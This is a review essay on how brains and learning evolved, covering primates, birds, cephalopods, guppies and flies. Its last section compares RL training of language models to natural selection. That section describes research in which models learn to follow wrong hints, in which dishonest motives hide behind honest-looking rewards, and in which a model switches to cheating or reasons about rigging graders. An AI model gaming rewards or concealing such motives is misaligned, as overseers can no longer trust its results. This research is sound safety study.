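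Absolute brain volume predicted self-control scores best, and much better than relative brain size did. This casts some doubt on the studies that adjust brain size for body size. Among the primates, species with more varied diets showed more self-control, but species living in larger groups didn't, which favours an ecological explanation over a social one.

Loyant and colleagues point out that some small-brained animals have since matched large-brained ones on these tasks, and that different tests that supposedly measure self-control often give inconsistent results. A low score may not mean low self-control, let alone low general ability.

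*Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent evidence for the social explanation. It combined 584 results from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals, and found a positive link between sociality and cognition. The link appeared in comparisons between species, between members of the same species, and between animals raised in different social conditions. It was about as strong in studies that measured brains as in studies that tested behaviour.

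This result is unlikely to be peculiar to primate data. But Speechley and colleagues looked for studies designed to test the social hypothesis, so their average can't show whether social life matters more than food. Most of the studies were also of primates, other mammals or birds, and the only invertebrates included were insects.

Comparisons within a species have a clear advantage because differences in ancestry are much smaller. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) review their own work on Australian magpies, among other animals, in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*. Magpies in larger groups did better on cognitive tests, and in some cases animals with better scores also reproduced more successfully. But growing up in a large group may give a magpie more practice. Social life would then improve the individual's cognition without having enlarged the brain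 of the species.

### Birds

Hardie and Cooney (2022) made a much larger comparison, of 1,886 bird species, in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*. They recorded diet, foraging method, migration, the bond between mates, cooperative breeding, territoriality and how developed the chicks are at hatching.

Foraging method mattered more for brain size than any other ecological or social feature. Birds that pick prey from leaves and bark had brains about 7% larger than expected compared with birds that fly out from a perch to catch insects. Diet made no detectable difference once the analysis included the other features. Hardie and Cooney suggest that some ways of getting food require more complicated movements, and that selection for these skills enlarged the brain.

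The social results mostly went against the social brain hypothesis. Species with lasting pair bonds did not have larger brains than solitary species, and species with weak or seasonal bonds had brains about 6% smaller. Cooperative breeding had no significant effect. But birds that defend a territory all year had brains about 4% larger than non-territorial birds, perhaps because they have to remember boundaries and neighbours. The bond measure covers only breeding partners, so it leaves out flocks and any rivalry within them.

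These effects are all weak, with each feature that mattered accounting for about 1% of the variation or less. When Hardie and Cooney analysed 13 major groups of birds separately, different features mattered in different groups, and in three groups none did. Some of those groups may have been too small or too uniform to show an effect. Still, a general rule about birds would be easier to believe if the same features mattered across the groups.

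### Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish

A mostly solitary lineage with large brains would show that a large brain doesn't require a demanding social life, even if social life helped produce large brains in primates. Primates are a much weaker test, because most of them have demanding social lives.

Cephalopods come close to the ideal case. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their large brains evolved separately from ours. Most live alone, breed once and die, and provide little or no care for their young. Many eat their own kind. Basava and colleagues found records of cannibalism for 21 of the 79 species they studied, and hardly any information either way for most of the rest. These are bad conditions for friendship, teaching or long-term alliances. Some squid form schools and some cuttlefish deceive rivals while courting, but cephalopods are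 far less social than baboons.

Before the analysis, Basava and colleagues registered their predictions that large brains would be associated with rich, complex habitats and not with sociality. They based these predictions on the cultural brain model's solitary route to a large brain, in which food is the main limit. The team read 3,933 papers and collected 115 kinds of information on all 79 species with comparable measurements of adult brains. Only habitat, depth and sociality had complete enough data for the main analysis.

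They compared the volume of the central nervous system across species, adjusting for body length, ancestry and how intensively scientists had studied each species. The results are in standard deviations of log brain size, each with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the model and data.

| Feature | Difference in brain size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on or near the seafloor, not in open water | +0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
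| Minimum depth, per standard deviation deeper | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum depth, per standard deviation deeper | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Lives in schools, not alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

The effect of a seafloor habitat was substantial. For comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in body length was associated with an increase of about 0.75 standard deviations in brain size. When the team grouped species by depth instead, those that live in the deep sea, or move there as adults, had smaller brains. Shallow water and the seafloor generally have more food and more kinds of prey than deep or open water, so these results match the predictions.

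Sociality showed no positive link with brain size. The estimate was nearly the same (−0.24) among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so octopuses, which are mostly solitary, don't explain the result. The uncertainty range still allows a small positive effect. There was also weak evidence that species that tolerate company without schooling have larger brains, but only 11 species fell into that category.

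The evidence about habitat is less direct than the headline result suggests. Nobody measured how many calories an intelligent octopus can get from a reef, so seafloor habitat serves as a proxy for both food and complexity. Data on predators and diet were too patchy to show whether either mattered. Basava and colleagues also point out that large brains could have allowed animals to move into complicated habitats, rather than the reverse. Some other trait that suits life on the seafloor might also have evolved together with a large brain. These limitations do not weaken the evidence against the claim that large brains need complicated societies.

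### A model of human brain growth

Correlations between living species can't show how much each kind of problem contributed to the evolution of the human brain. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to estimate these contributions by modelling how a growing individual divides its energy among its brain, its reproductive tissue and the rest of its body. In the model, the brain produces skills that help the individual obtain more energy, and selection favours the growth pattern that leaves the most offspring.

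The model combined four kinds of challenge in varying proportions: getting food alone, getting it with companions, competing with another individual, and competing as a group against another group. Brains and bodies of human size evolved in the model when 60% of the challenges were ecological and faced alone, 30% were cooperative, and 10% were contests between groups. Competition between individuals, which is the core of the Machiavellian hypothesis, appeared unimportant.

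These percentages describe the mix of problems that the simulated people faced, not shares of the brain's growth. González-Forero and Gardner attribute the brain's expansion to the ecological problems, perhaps with a strong boost from culture. Their approach improves on correlations because it includes a mechanism. But a good match shows only that this mix could have produced a human brain if the model's assumptions about skill and energy are right. In Gavrilets's simulation, which used different assumptions, contests between groups played a much larger role.

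### Brains that got smaller

Brains sometimes shrink as species evolve, so a bigger brain is not always better. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that among American monkeys, the best brain size for a fruit-eating species in which several males and females mate is about twice that for a leaf-eater living in a harem. It is also about twice that for a fruit-eater that is monogamous or in which a female has several mates. Brain size in this group adapts fast by evolutionary standards, covering half the distance to a new optimum in about 1.3 million years.

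Marmosets and tamarins are the clearest case. The researchers searched the primate family tree for changes in relative brain size, without using data on diet or society, and found a 78% probability of a downward shift near the origin of these small monkeys. They link the shift to a change in mating system, though they warn that few species in the data have that system.

The evidence is weaker for primates as a whole. Switching to leaves lowered the predicted brain size by almost half over the full 73 million years in one comparison and by about a third in another, but the standard errors were nearly as large as the estimates or larger. The model for all primates also measures only differences between lineages, so leaf-eaters' brains may have shrunk or may just have grown more slowly than those of their fruit-eating relatives. Fossils could distinguish these possibilities, but the analysis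 used only living species.

Grabowski and colleagues offer two explanations for the small brains of leaf-eaters. The large gut needed to digest leaves may compete with the brain for energy, as in the expensive tissue hypothesis. Or early primates may have needed large brains to find fruit, and brains shrank in lineages that gave up fruit because they were no longer useful enough. If the second explanation is right, a fruit-eater can keep its large brain for millions of years without any new pressure to enlarge it. The correlation between eating fruit and brain size would then reflect what maintains a large brain and might have little to do with what first produced it.

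Living in groups doesn't always go with having a larger brain, either. Hardie and Cooney cite a study of woodpeckers in which species that live in stable groups had smaller brains. Group members are often close relatives who depend on each other, so they may have less need to outwit their companions. Each bird may also have fewer problems to solve alone.

### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

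Nearly all these studies treat brain size as a stand-in for cognitive ability. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) tested that assumption by giving three lemur species 16 tasks that other researchers had already given to chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and macaques. Ten tasks involved objects, such as following a reward as cups changed places. Six involved other individuals, such as using a person's gestures to find food.

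The grey mouse lemur has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is about 368. Yet mouse lemurs remembered where food was in 67% of trials, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and the seven species tested didn't differ significantly in their overall scores on the social tasks. Apes did better with objects. Chimpanzees outscored all three lemur species overall, and apes and baboons were generally better than lemurs at keeping track of things in space.

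These results are weak evidence that a mouse lemur is about as clever as an ape. Many of the tasks offered only two or three cups, so an animal that guessed still got a reward fairly often. Some fish and insects also manage basic number tasks. Other tasks were too hard to separate the species, or required nimble hands. Only one lemur used a tool successfully, and none copied the human demonstrator. On a task meant to test whether animals understand intentions, lemurs and monkeys beat apes, possibly by choosing whichever cup the experimenter's hand had moved towards. Fichtel and colleagues don't think lemurs match larger-brained primates in general. Their results are better evidence that this set of tests is insensitive than that brain size is irrelevant, but they show that a 200-fold difference in brain volume can have surprisingly little effect on a test score.

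Adjusting brain size for body size can make it a worse guide to cognitive ability. Capuchin monkeys have larger brains relative to their body size than gorillas do, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites the pair as an example of relative brain size failing to match cognitive ability.

Total volume can also hide large changes inside the brain. When a primate lineage switches from night to day, its visual regions tend to grow and its regions for smell tend to shrink. Powell and colleagues observe that these changes partly cancel out in the total. Selection for better eyesight can also enlarge a brain without making it any better at solving new problems. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* therefore recommends measuring particular regions and mental operations. Such measurements would help explain what each brain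 is good at, but the size of a region tied to one task is even less informative about general intelligence than the size of the whole brain.

### Which conditions recur

Other lineages make it hard to defend any rule about group size. Among carnivorans (dogs, cats, bears and their relatives), an early analysis linked sociality to large brains. But *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that the link disappeared when researchers excluded the dog family. It also reports that bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains, although they are largely solitary. Basava and colleagues review further exceptions. Among whales and dolphins, species in mid-sized groups have the largest brains. In some reptiles and in African mole-rats, solitary species have larger brains than social ones. In hoofed mammals, however, both social and ecological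 features predict brain size.

Social complexity may therefore favour large brains only under particular conditions. Hardie and Cooney discuss the idea that it favours them where unrelated individuals compete within a group, as in many primate societies, but not where close relatives cooperate. The territorial birds and the woodpeckers fit this idea. González-Forero and Gardner's model doesn't, because competition between individuals plays no role in human brain growth in that model.

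Ecological links turn up more regularly. Larger brains are associated with eating fruit or having large home ranges in primates, with certain foraging methods in birds, and with seafloor habitats in cephalopods. *Why big brains?* reports ecological links in carnivorans and both ecological and social links in primates. A plausible common factor is that more skilful animals can get more food. However, "ecology" covers so many features that at least one is likely to correlate with brain size in almost any lineage, whereas the narrower claim about group size is easier to disprove. No single diet or habitat predicts larger brains in every lineage. Eating fruit, for example, predicts them in primates but not in birds.

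Vertebrates with large brains tend to have more time or parental support while their brains grow. Birds that hatch helpless and depend on their parents have larger brains than birds that hatch ready to run about. In primates and carnivorans, large brains go with long development, few offspring and long lives. Cephalopods are an exception, since they grow large brains without parental care and most die soon after breeding.

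## What happens when brains and learning are selected in experiments?

Comparisons between species don't establish cause and effect, as with fruit eating and large brains in primates. A selection experiment can, because the researcher controls which animals breed. Researchers usually start with several populations from the same stock, breed some under one rule and the rest under another rule or none, and compare the descendants. A difference in only one population could be due to chance, but if it appears in every population bred under the same rule, the rule is almost certainly the cause.

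Selection experiments also reveal trade-offs. If fish selected only for brain size end up with smaller guts, the two traits are probably connected. Comparing species gives weaker evidence, because two species that differ in brain and gut size usually differ in many other ways too.

In artificial selection, the researcher measures a trait and uses the results to choose which animals breed. In experimental evolution, the researcher sets up an environment in which the trait should help, and the animals breed without being chosen. A fly that learns very well but lays half as many eggs as other flies would be chosen to breed under artificial selection for learning, but might well leave fewer descendants than the others under experimental evolution.

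### Guppies with larger brains

*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes how Alexander Kotrschal's team bred guppies for large and small brains. The team started with three populations of 75 pairs. Because a live guppy's brain can't be weighed, they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They scored each fish by comparing its brain with the average for its body length, then added the father's score to the mother's. In each population, the offspring of the top fifth of pairs founded a large-brained line, and those of the bottom fifth founded a small-brained one.

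Selection changed relative brain size in guppies within two generations. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines then differed by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons than the small-brained fish. Because these figures compare lines selected in opposite directions, each line probably differed from ordinary guppies by less.

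Cauchoix and Chaine warn that two generations are too few to separate inheritance from the effects of upbringing, and that a proper test would be to stop selecting and see whether the difference lasts. The gap kept growing in later generations, which makes upbringing a less likely explanation. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* attributes the speed of the response to genetic variants that the guppies already carried. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how easily new variants arise, and a much larger change would require them.

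To test learning, the team placed a card with two symbols on one side of a female's tank and a card with four on the other, and put food by only one of them. Later they showed the cards without food and noted which way she swam first. Large-brained females did better. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested other explanations. The small-brained fish may have eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, or the large-brained fish may have been hungrier or already preferred four symbols.

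Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, reply that every fish ate daily, because the experiment provided its only food, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. Their evidence on hunger is weaker. A feeding test found no significant difference, but with only 24 females it could easily have missed a modest one. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence, because it found that large-brained males learned a maze faster when the reward was access to females, which hunger can't explain.

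The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as the expensive tissue hypothesis predicts. The fish didn't make up for the smaller gut by eating more or digesting better, and *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* reports that large-brained females grew more slowly when young. Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the hypothesis, is wary of extending the result beyond guppies in National Geographic's *scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, because other species may make different trade-offs to support large brains.

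### Guppies and predators

Kotrschal and his colleagues tested whether larger brains help guppies survive. They built six artificial streams, with shallows where guppies could hide, and put 800 adults in each, half of them large-brained. Six weeks later they added a pike cichlid, which eats guppies, and counted the survivors every week.

At week 20, 50.2% of large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival (38.3% for large-brained males and 40.0% for small-brained males). Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are also more colourful and therefore easier to spot.

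This is good evidence that a larger brain can help a female avoid being eaten, but it doesn't measure her overall fitness. The researchers fed the fish almost as much as they would eat, so a small gut mattered less than it might when food is scarce. They also counted the surviving females but not their offspring. By a rough calculation, having 15% more surviving females would give no advantage if each left 13% fewer offspring.

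Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, tried the reverse approach. They put ordinary guppies, 180 at a time, in a tank with a predator until 13% to 23% were left, then compared the survivors' brains with those of control guppies that had seen and smelled the predator from behind glass. Male survivors did not differ from the controls. Among females, large survivors had larger brains for their body size than the controls, but small survivors had smaller ones, and the pattern varied between runs.

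This isn't a failed replication, because the earlier study used lines already selected for different brain sizes. But if predators simply spared the larger-brained fish, the surviving females should have had larger brains at every body size. Vega-Trejo and colleagues also cite a study of killifish in which males had smaller brains at sites with predators.

### Fruit flies that had to remember

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki used experimental evolution to select for learning itself. Mery (2003) describes the steps in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*.

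1. For three hours, 150 flies in a dark cage could lay eggs on orange jelly or pineapple jelly. One of the two contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid.
2. For the next six hours, the flies had fresh dishes of both jellies, with no quinine in either.
3. The next generation came only from eggs laid in the last three hours, on the fruit that had never been bitter.

The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn liking for orange helped a fly's descendants in half the generations and hurt them in the rest. Eight populations lived under these conditions, and eight control populations lived the same way but without quinine.

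At the start, encountering quinine did not detectably affect where the flies later laid their eggs. From about the fifteenth generation, flies in the selected populations consistently favoured the right fruit. Their inborn preferences hadn't changed, and they were no better at detecting the fruits.

Selection had mainly made the flies learn faster. In generation 47, the selected flies shifted their preference after a single 45-minute session with quinine, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. Given 315 minutes, the controls did as well as the selected flies. The selected flies also remembered for longer. According to Kawecki in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, they still showed a preference three hours after training, whereas the controls had lost most of theirs within one hour.

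In theory, learning is worthwhile when the right choice changes between generations but stays the same within each one, as it did with the alternating fruits. But Mery found that learning could also improve in populations for which the same fruit was right in every generation. One likely reason is that the flies' inborn preference was still far from perfect, so learning could still improve their choices.

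In these unchanging environments, the chance to learn had opposite effects on inborn preferences. Where orange was always right, flies that could learn this evolved a weaker inborn liking for orange than flies that got no lesson. Where pineapple was always right, flies that got a lesson evolved a stronger inborn liking for pineapple than those that didn't. Kawecki's tentative explanation is that the effect of learning depended on the flies' original preferences. They already leaned towards orange, laying about 57% of their eggs on it, so a lesson let flies with a weak liking for orange catch up with the rest, which made inborn differences matter less. They laid only about 40% of their eggs on pineapple. Flies strongly biased against it rarely tried it and learned little, while less biased flies learned more, so the lesson widened the gap between them.

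### The price of learning faster

Mery and Kawecki then tested whether the selected flies had become worse at anything. They put eggs from each population in a vial with eggs from a white-eyed strain and too little food for all the larvae. Flies from the control populations made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but flies from the selected populations made up only about 55%. That is a drop from four survivors for every white-eyed survivor to about 1.2. Crosses between the selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

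The selected flies also aged faster. Females lived 15% shorter lives than the controls, and males 10% shorter. With plenty of food, however, the selected flies survived to adulthood as often as the controls, grew as large, and laid as many eggs when young. A laboratory that kept its flies well fed could easily have concluded that better learning had no drawbacks.

The trade-offs also appear when researchers select for other traits. Flies selected for survival on very poor food became worse at learning. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from long-lived populations scored almost 40% lower on a learning test early in life. Kawecki thinks ageing matters little in nature because few flies live long enough to grow old, but hungry larvae are common. The trade-off between learning and surviving on poor food would then explain why wild flies learn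 slowly even though they carry the genetic variation to do better.

The trade-offs vary by animal and trait. Better learning didn't make flies more vulnerable to parasitic wasps, and *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found only modest trade-offs for fast learning in one such wasp.

### Rivals, companions and upbringing

Some fly experiments bear on the social explanations of intelligence. In one that Kawecki describes, males and females spent either two weeks or 18 hours together in each generation. After 21 generations, males from the two-week populations had become better at learning to recognise unreceptive females. In another, reported by Zimmer (2014) in *The New York Times*, Brian Hollis and Kawecki forced flies into monogamy, so males no longer fought over females or chose among them. After a few dozen generations, the males were worse at learning.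 Competition for mates may therefore help maintain learning ability, even in an animal whose social life is nothing like a primate's.

The Australian magpies mentioned in the previous section offer a contrast because nobody controlled their breeding. Ashton and colleagues studied 14 wild groups of 3 to 12 birds and gave them four tests: resisting an impulse, learning an association, learning its reversal, and remembering a place. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Birds in larger groups scored higher, and differences in food intake, body size or fear of new objects didn't explain this. Females with higher scores also tended to reproduce more successfully.

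Selection for intelligence in large groups could produce this pattern, but so could the extra practice mentioned earlier. Even if all the magpies carry much the same genes, a chick with eleven companions has more individuals to keep track of than a chick with two. Tests of adults alone can't distinguish the effect of this practice from a history in which quick learners left more offspring in large groups.

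Ashton and colleagues also tested young birds 100, 200 and 300 days after they left the nest, and their scores became linked to group size only as they grew older. That favours upbringing over genes as the explanation, though some genes also take effect late. Swapping eggs between large and small groups would be a better test, because it would show whether a chick's score depends on its genetic parents or on the group that raises it.

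The answer also determines whether the females' breeding success could make the population cleverer over generations. If practice alone makes some females cleverer, their chicks don't inherit the advantage, so these females could keep leaving more chicks than the others without any such change.

### How broad the gains were

Selection on one task sometimes improved performance on others. Mery and Kawecki's flies also learned better with apple and tomato, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. They were better at linking an airborne smell to violent shaking too, although the punishment was different and the task had nothing to do with laying eggs. They remembered this link better a day later, although selection had only required them to remember for about six hours. Kawecki concludes that selection had improved a fairly general ability to learn from bad experiences.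 However, every task involved learning about smells, and an attempt to select directly for learning to link smell with shaking failed.

Selection can also favour learning about one kind of cue over another. Aimee Dunlap studied this with David Stephens, whose theory of when learning is worthwhile came up earlier. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) describes their experiment, in which egg-laying sites differed in colour and smell, and quinine made some bitter. Colour was the better guide to which site to avoid in some populations, and smell in others.

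If bitterness goes with blue nine times in ten but with a particular smell only half the time, a fly that learns about colour will usually choose well, while one that learns about smell will do no better than chance. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) reports that after 40 generations, some populations had become better at learning about smell than colour, and others the reverse, as the theory predicted. This is an unusually direct test because the species and the punishment stayed the same and only the reliability of the cues differed. Dunlap's laboratory can't continue with these flies because it reports losing its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown (Cognition on the Wing, *experimental evolution of cognition*).

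The limit was clearer in guppies. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times, with 30 trials after each switch. An animal that works out that the rewarded colour keeps switching can change its choice after one or two mistakes, so it should improve from one switch to the next.

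Large-brained females, whose brains were about 15% larger than those of small-brained females, relearned faster after each switch. They also made more errors on the first trial after it, which Boussard and colleagues take as a sign that they remembered the old answer better. But neither group worked out the rule, and both got worse as the switches went on. At the end of the last round, large-brained fish chose correctly 68.3% of the time and small-brained fish 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

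No experiment has bred an animal with intelligence nearly as broad as a human's. These experiments could hardly have done so, because they lasted a few dozen generations at most and selected for brain size or success at a narrow task, not for the ability to solve many kinds of problems.

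## How far does training work like natural selection?

Breeding guppies for larger brains and training a model with RL both make some variants more common than others. In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes how a trait's average changes under any process of this kind. In one common form it reads

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of a trait an individual has, such as a wolf's leg length, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average between generations. An individual's relative fitness, *w*, is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring and negative when they leave fewer. Δ*z* is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. E is the average over all parents, and multiplying by *w* gives more weight to those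 with more offspring. The equation splits the change into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission.

Suppose two wolves have 70 cm legs and leave one pup each, while two others have 80 cm legs and leave three each. Suppose also that each pup has only one parent. The average is two pups, so *w* is 0.5 for the short-legged wolves and 1.5 for the long-legged ones, and the covariance is 2.5 cm. If food is scarce and every pup's legs grow 1 cm shorter than its parent's, the transmission term is −1 cm. The average leg length rises by 1.5 cm, from 75 to 76.5.

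The Price equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions and holds whatever causes the change, so it is easy to apply to training but can't show that training resembles evolution in any deeper way.

### Traits the reward never mentions

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. Their population is made up of prompt-answer pairs, and *w* is a pair's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. A trait is anything a researcher can score in a pair, such as flattery. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero, leaving only the selection term.

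Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers have a formal tone but only 20% of the wrong ones do, so 40% of all answers are formal. An update then raises the share of right answers to 60% without favouring either tone among the right answers. Now 44% of all answers are formal, although the reward does not depend on tone. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to what happened in the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness from 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

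Their simplest test used a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality score determined how likely each answer was to earn a reward. The researchers also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was less common among them. The equation reproduced these changes exactly. The trait couldn't spread if no answer had it at the start.

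They then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. The share of hints that were right varied by run, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Models trained with hints that were right 25% of the time or less, or with no hints, hardly followed them. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means following every wrong hint.

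With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time helps a model that can't do the sum. The habit spread because it increased reward, even though copying wasn't one of the criteria for reward, so it isn't hitchhiking in quite the same sense as a fox's floppy ears. Copying may be the more worrying case for safety, because the reward was correct and the model still learned to defer to wrong suggestions.

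The equation also worked for traits inside a network. In a model with two billion parameters, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of its internal activity as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with failure generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To get this result, the researchers froze the layers up to the one they measured. Otherwise the network might have started to represent the same feature differently, and the transmission term would no longer have been zero.

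These tests show that researchers can estimate the terms accurately in a real network, but not that they can forecast what training will do, because calculating *w* requires the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a form of accounting.

### How fast a way of thinking spreads

A forecast needs a rule for how the probabilities change. Biologists often use replicator dynamics, in which types that do better than average become more common. With only two types, the equation is

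d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*

where *p* is the share of the population with the trait, *t* is time, and *g* is the difference in fitness between those with the trait and those without. In RL, *p* can be the share of answers that use a certain way of thinking, and *g* the difference in average reward. This is the selection term of the Price equation for a trait that is either present or absent. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when nearly all the answers are alike, because selection then has little variation to work on.

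The calculation is easier with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which rise by the reward gap *g* in each unit of time. The log-odds are about −4.6 at 1% and 0 at 50%, so with a gap of 0.1, a way of thinking that starts in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 46 time units. With a gap of 0.2, it takes about 23. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% increases the time with the smaller gap only from about 46 units to about 69.

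At least one learning rule behaves like natural selection. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin about a simple rule that makes an action more likely when it is rewarded. As the rule's steps shrink towards zero, its behaviour over any fixed period approaches replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection.

The most basic form of RL on a network, plain policy gradient, is less kind to rare traits. It adjusts a parameter in proportion to how much a small change in that parameter would raise the average reward. If the parameter is the log-odds of a way of thinking, that effect is *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*, so the log-odds barely move while the trait is rare. Converting the change back into a share brings in *p*(1 − *p*) again:

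d*p*/d*t* = [*p*(1 − *p*)]² × *g*

With a gap of 0.1, going from 1% to 50% under policy gradient takes about 1,080 time units, and going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 10,100. The 1,080 isn't directly comparable to the 46 under replicator dynamics, because the two rules use different time units. But starting from a share ten times smaller takes about nine times as long under policy gradient, and only one and a half times as long under replicator dynamics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same squared factor for the probability that a model uses a particular strategy.

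Real training runs differ from this equation. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* run, boosts right answers more when few in the group are right. Training also uses a limited sample of answers, so a way of thinking with a 1% chance of appearing in any one answer appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. The update can't directly reinforce it in the other groups.

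The research group Geodesic used a toy model of policy gradient to study two strategies that earn the same reward. Under replicator dynamics the ratio between them would stay constant, but under policy gradient the more common one keeps increasing its share. When the simulation sampled a limited number of answers at each step, two strategies that started out equally common could end up with very different frequencies. This resembles genetic drift, except that policy gradient amplifies leads gained by chance early on.

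So the way a model thinks before RL can determine how it thinks afterwards. In another of Geodesic's simulations, an honest motive and a dishonest one produced the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere, so the reward curves looked the same whichever motive was becoming dominant. A strategy that gets more reward can still take over eventually. When an honest approach solved 80% of tasks and cheating always worked, a model that rarely cheated at first learned the honest approach, then switched to cheating if training went on long enough.

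### Why variety could favour general habits

All these calculations assume that training has one task and a fixed reward gap. *Physics of RL* proposes a toy model with many tasks, in which the trained model's skills also improve as it practises. It sorts every attempt into one of two groups, according to whether the trained model reasons about what will earn reward or just does the task. A model can seek reward in this sense without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig a coding test but reasons that a grader would probably catch it, so it does the work properly.

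Three quantities decide which group wins.

- The skill gap is how much more reward an attempt earns when the model reasons about reward than when it doesn't.
- Learnability is how quickly each approach improves with practice.
- Transfer is how much learning in one environment carries over to another.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a higher score and the direct approach doesn't catch up in time. It can also win without a head start if it improves much faster. A small lead tends to grow, because the model gets more practice at the approach it uses more often.

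Because general habits transfer between environments, training in more environments favors them over local tricks. Suppose a week of training in one environment raises the log-odds of a general habit by 1 there and by 0.2 in every other environment, while a trick that works in only one environment gains 1 there and nothing elsewhere. With 11 environments, each getting a week of training, the habit gains 3 in each, while each trick still gains 1. If the developers have only one week to divide equally among all 11, the habit gains about 0.27 and each trick about 0.09, so both grow more slowly, but the habit's log-odds still rise three times as fast.

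In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the number of environments it needs to dominate by roughly the same factor. The result held in simulations where environments differed in similarity and difficulty, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

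That condition does most of the work. The model also assumes that:

- both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score;
- getting better at one doesn't help with the other;
- transfer from different environments simply adds up;
- all the environments are present from the start;
- longer reasoning carries no penalty.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of these assumptions are unrealistic, and some of them work against reward-seeking. For example, a model that reasons about its grader could presumably also use what it has learned about the task itself, and allowing for this would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

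Readers raised good objections to the post. One wanted its model to account for the effort of learning a skill. If skills take effort to learn, a habit that works everywhere might become dominant however rare it was at first, because an AI with that habit wouldn't need to learn a separate skill for each environment. But if reasoning about reward only works when combined with skill at the task, it may not be worth the extra effort to learn. Another reader suspected that motives tied to a particular task might lead an AI to better strategies than general thoughts about reward would.

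A third objection was that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. This seems right to me as a reading of the mathematics, which favours whatever helps in many environments, whether or not it involves graders. Careful planning, checking one's work and general problem-solving would be favoured too.

The evidence so far that RL produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues measured a growth in reward-seeking in o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, a model with openly published training stages, and found no such growth.

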